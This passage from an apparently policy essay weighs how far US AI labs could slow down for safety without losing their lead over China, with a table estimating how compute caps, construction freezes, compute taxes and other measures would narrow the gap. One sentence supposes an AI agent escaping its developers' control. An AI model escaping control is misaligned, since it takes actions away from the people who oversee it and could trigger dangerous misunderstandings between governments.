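Amodei would ideally like an extra year or two of study, but he estimates the whole American lead at 6 to 12 months. The United States could take that extra year or two without falling behind only if China slowed as well, or if the lead grew first.

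If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs might slow somewhat too, because they learn from American models by training on their answers and copying approaches that work. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, 130 days later. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so the timing doesn't prove that it followed OpenAI. But China has trailed for three years and has never had to advance the frontier by itself, and it would probably progress more slowly if it had to.

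Export controls could extend the US lead. Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten them. The controls fit well with a slowdown because they restrict chips, the one resource China can't easily replace. But a shortage of foreign chips also gives Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own. If those efforts succeed, the controls will have extended the lead for some years but created a stronger competitor later.

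The last reply is that the two countries could slow down together. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement. Amodei praised the incident channel and wants the two countries to coordinate further on safety while the export controls stay in place.

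A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But it wouldn't limit training, and a limit would need inspections that neither country has agreed to. China also has reason to distrust a US offer to slow down together, because the United States is ahead and is trying to cut off China's supply of chips.

How much of the American lead over China should be given up for safety work depends on what people fear. Someone who mainly fears Chinese power should want to keep nearly all of it, while someone who thinks a misaligned system would be about equally disastrous whoever built it should be willing to give up most of it. The lead helps prevent that disaster only if developers use the extra time to make their systems safer.

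### What each measure would do to the gap

The table uses the earlier estimates of how much each measure would slow American labs. It assumes that the measure affects all the leading labs, that China keeps improving by the usual 14 points a year, and that the gap starts at July's 5.2 points.

| Measure | American loss | Effect on the gap with China |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a finished model | Little or none | Unchanged or wider, since Chinese labs have less to copy |
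| Delaying training for six weeks | About 1 point, once | Narrower by a little under a month |
| A 60-day waiting period | 5 to 30 days per model | Narrower by up to a month with each model |
| Capping capability research at 20 percent of compute | 3 to 6 points a year | Closes in 10 to 21 months |
| A federal construction freeze | 7 to 8 points a year, possibly after a year or two | Closes in 8 to 9 months once the loss begins |
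| A long moratorium in Texas | 31 to 39 days, once | Narrower by about five weeks |
| A 3 percent compute tax | 3 to 4 days, once | Almost unchanged |
| A 100 percent compute tax | About 3 points, once | Narrower by two and a half to three months |

The times in the table are probably too short. If the gap is *G* points, American progress falls by *L* points a year, and a share *f* of that loss passes on to China because its labs follow American ones, the gap closes in

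*G* / (*L*(1 − *f*)) years.

If half of the loss passes on, every closing time doubles. If the starting gap is Astra's lead of almost ten points over Kimi K3, the times nearly double again, and a 20 percent cap would take three to seven years to erase the lead. Nobody has measured *f*, the share of the loss that passes on, and it could well fall as Chinese labs get better at research.

If only one American lab adopts a measure, the American lead over China barely changes, because another American company soon moves to the front. An agreement among all the American labs would shorten that lead by roughly the length of the agreement. Domestic rivals therefore make one lab's slowdown less effective, but also less likely to help China catch up.

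Construction limits could send data centres abroad as well as to other states. If an American lab built in the Gulf because it couldn't build in Ohio, it would still have its chips, so the limit would neither slow the lab much nor help China. A foreign site might be easier for spies to enter, though. Europe could not take on many projects quickly. It has less than 5 percent of the world's AI compute, and Freedom Bunker reports that public opposition there has already delayed or cancelled about $42 billion of investment.

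The export ban in the Sanders bill would block most of this movement. Freedom Bunker warns that China would then supply America's allies. That seems unlikely to happen soon on a large scale, because China is itself short of advanced chips. Without an export ban, a construction freeze would leave American chipmakers with unsold stock and a strong reason to lobby for sales to China. If they succeeded, the freeze would slow American labs and speed up Chinese ones.

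The measures also differ in how quickly the United States could reverse them if a Chinese lab came close to catching up. A lab under a compute cap could switch its chips back to capability research almost immediately. After a construction freeze, the lab would wait about two years for a new data centre, while a Chinese competitor with enough chips could open one in less than 12 months.
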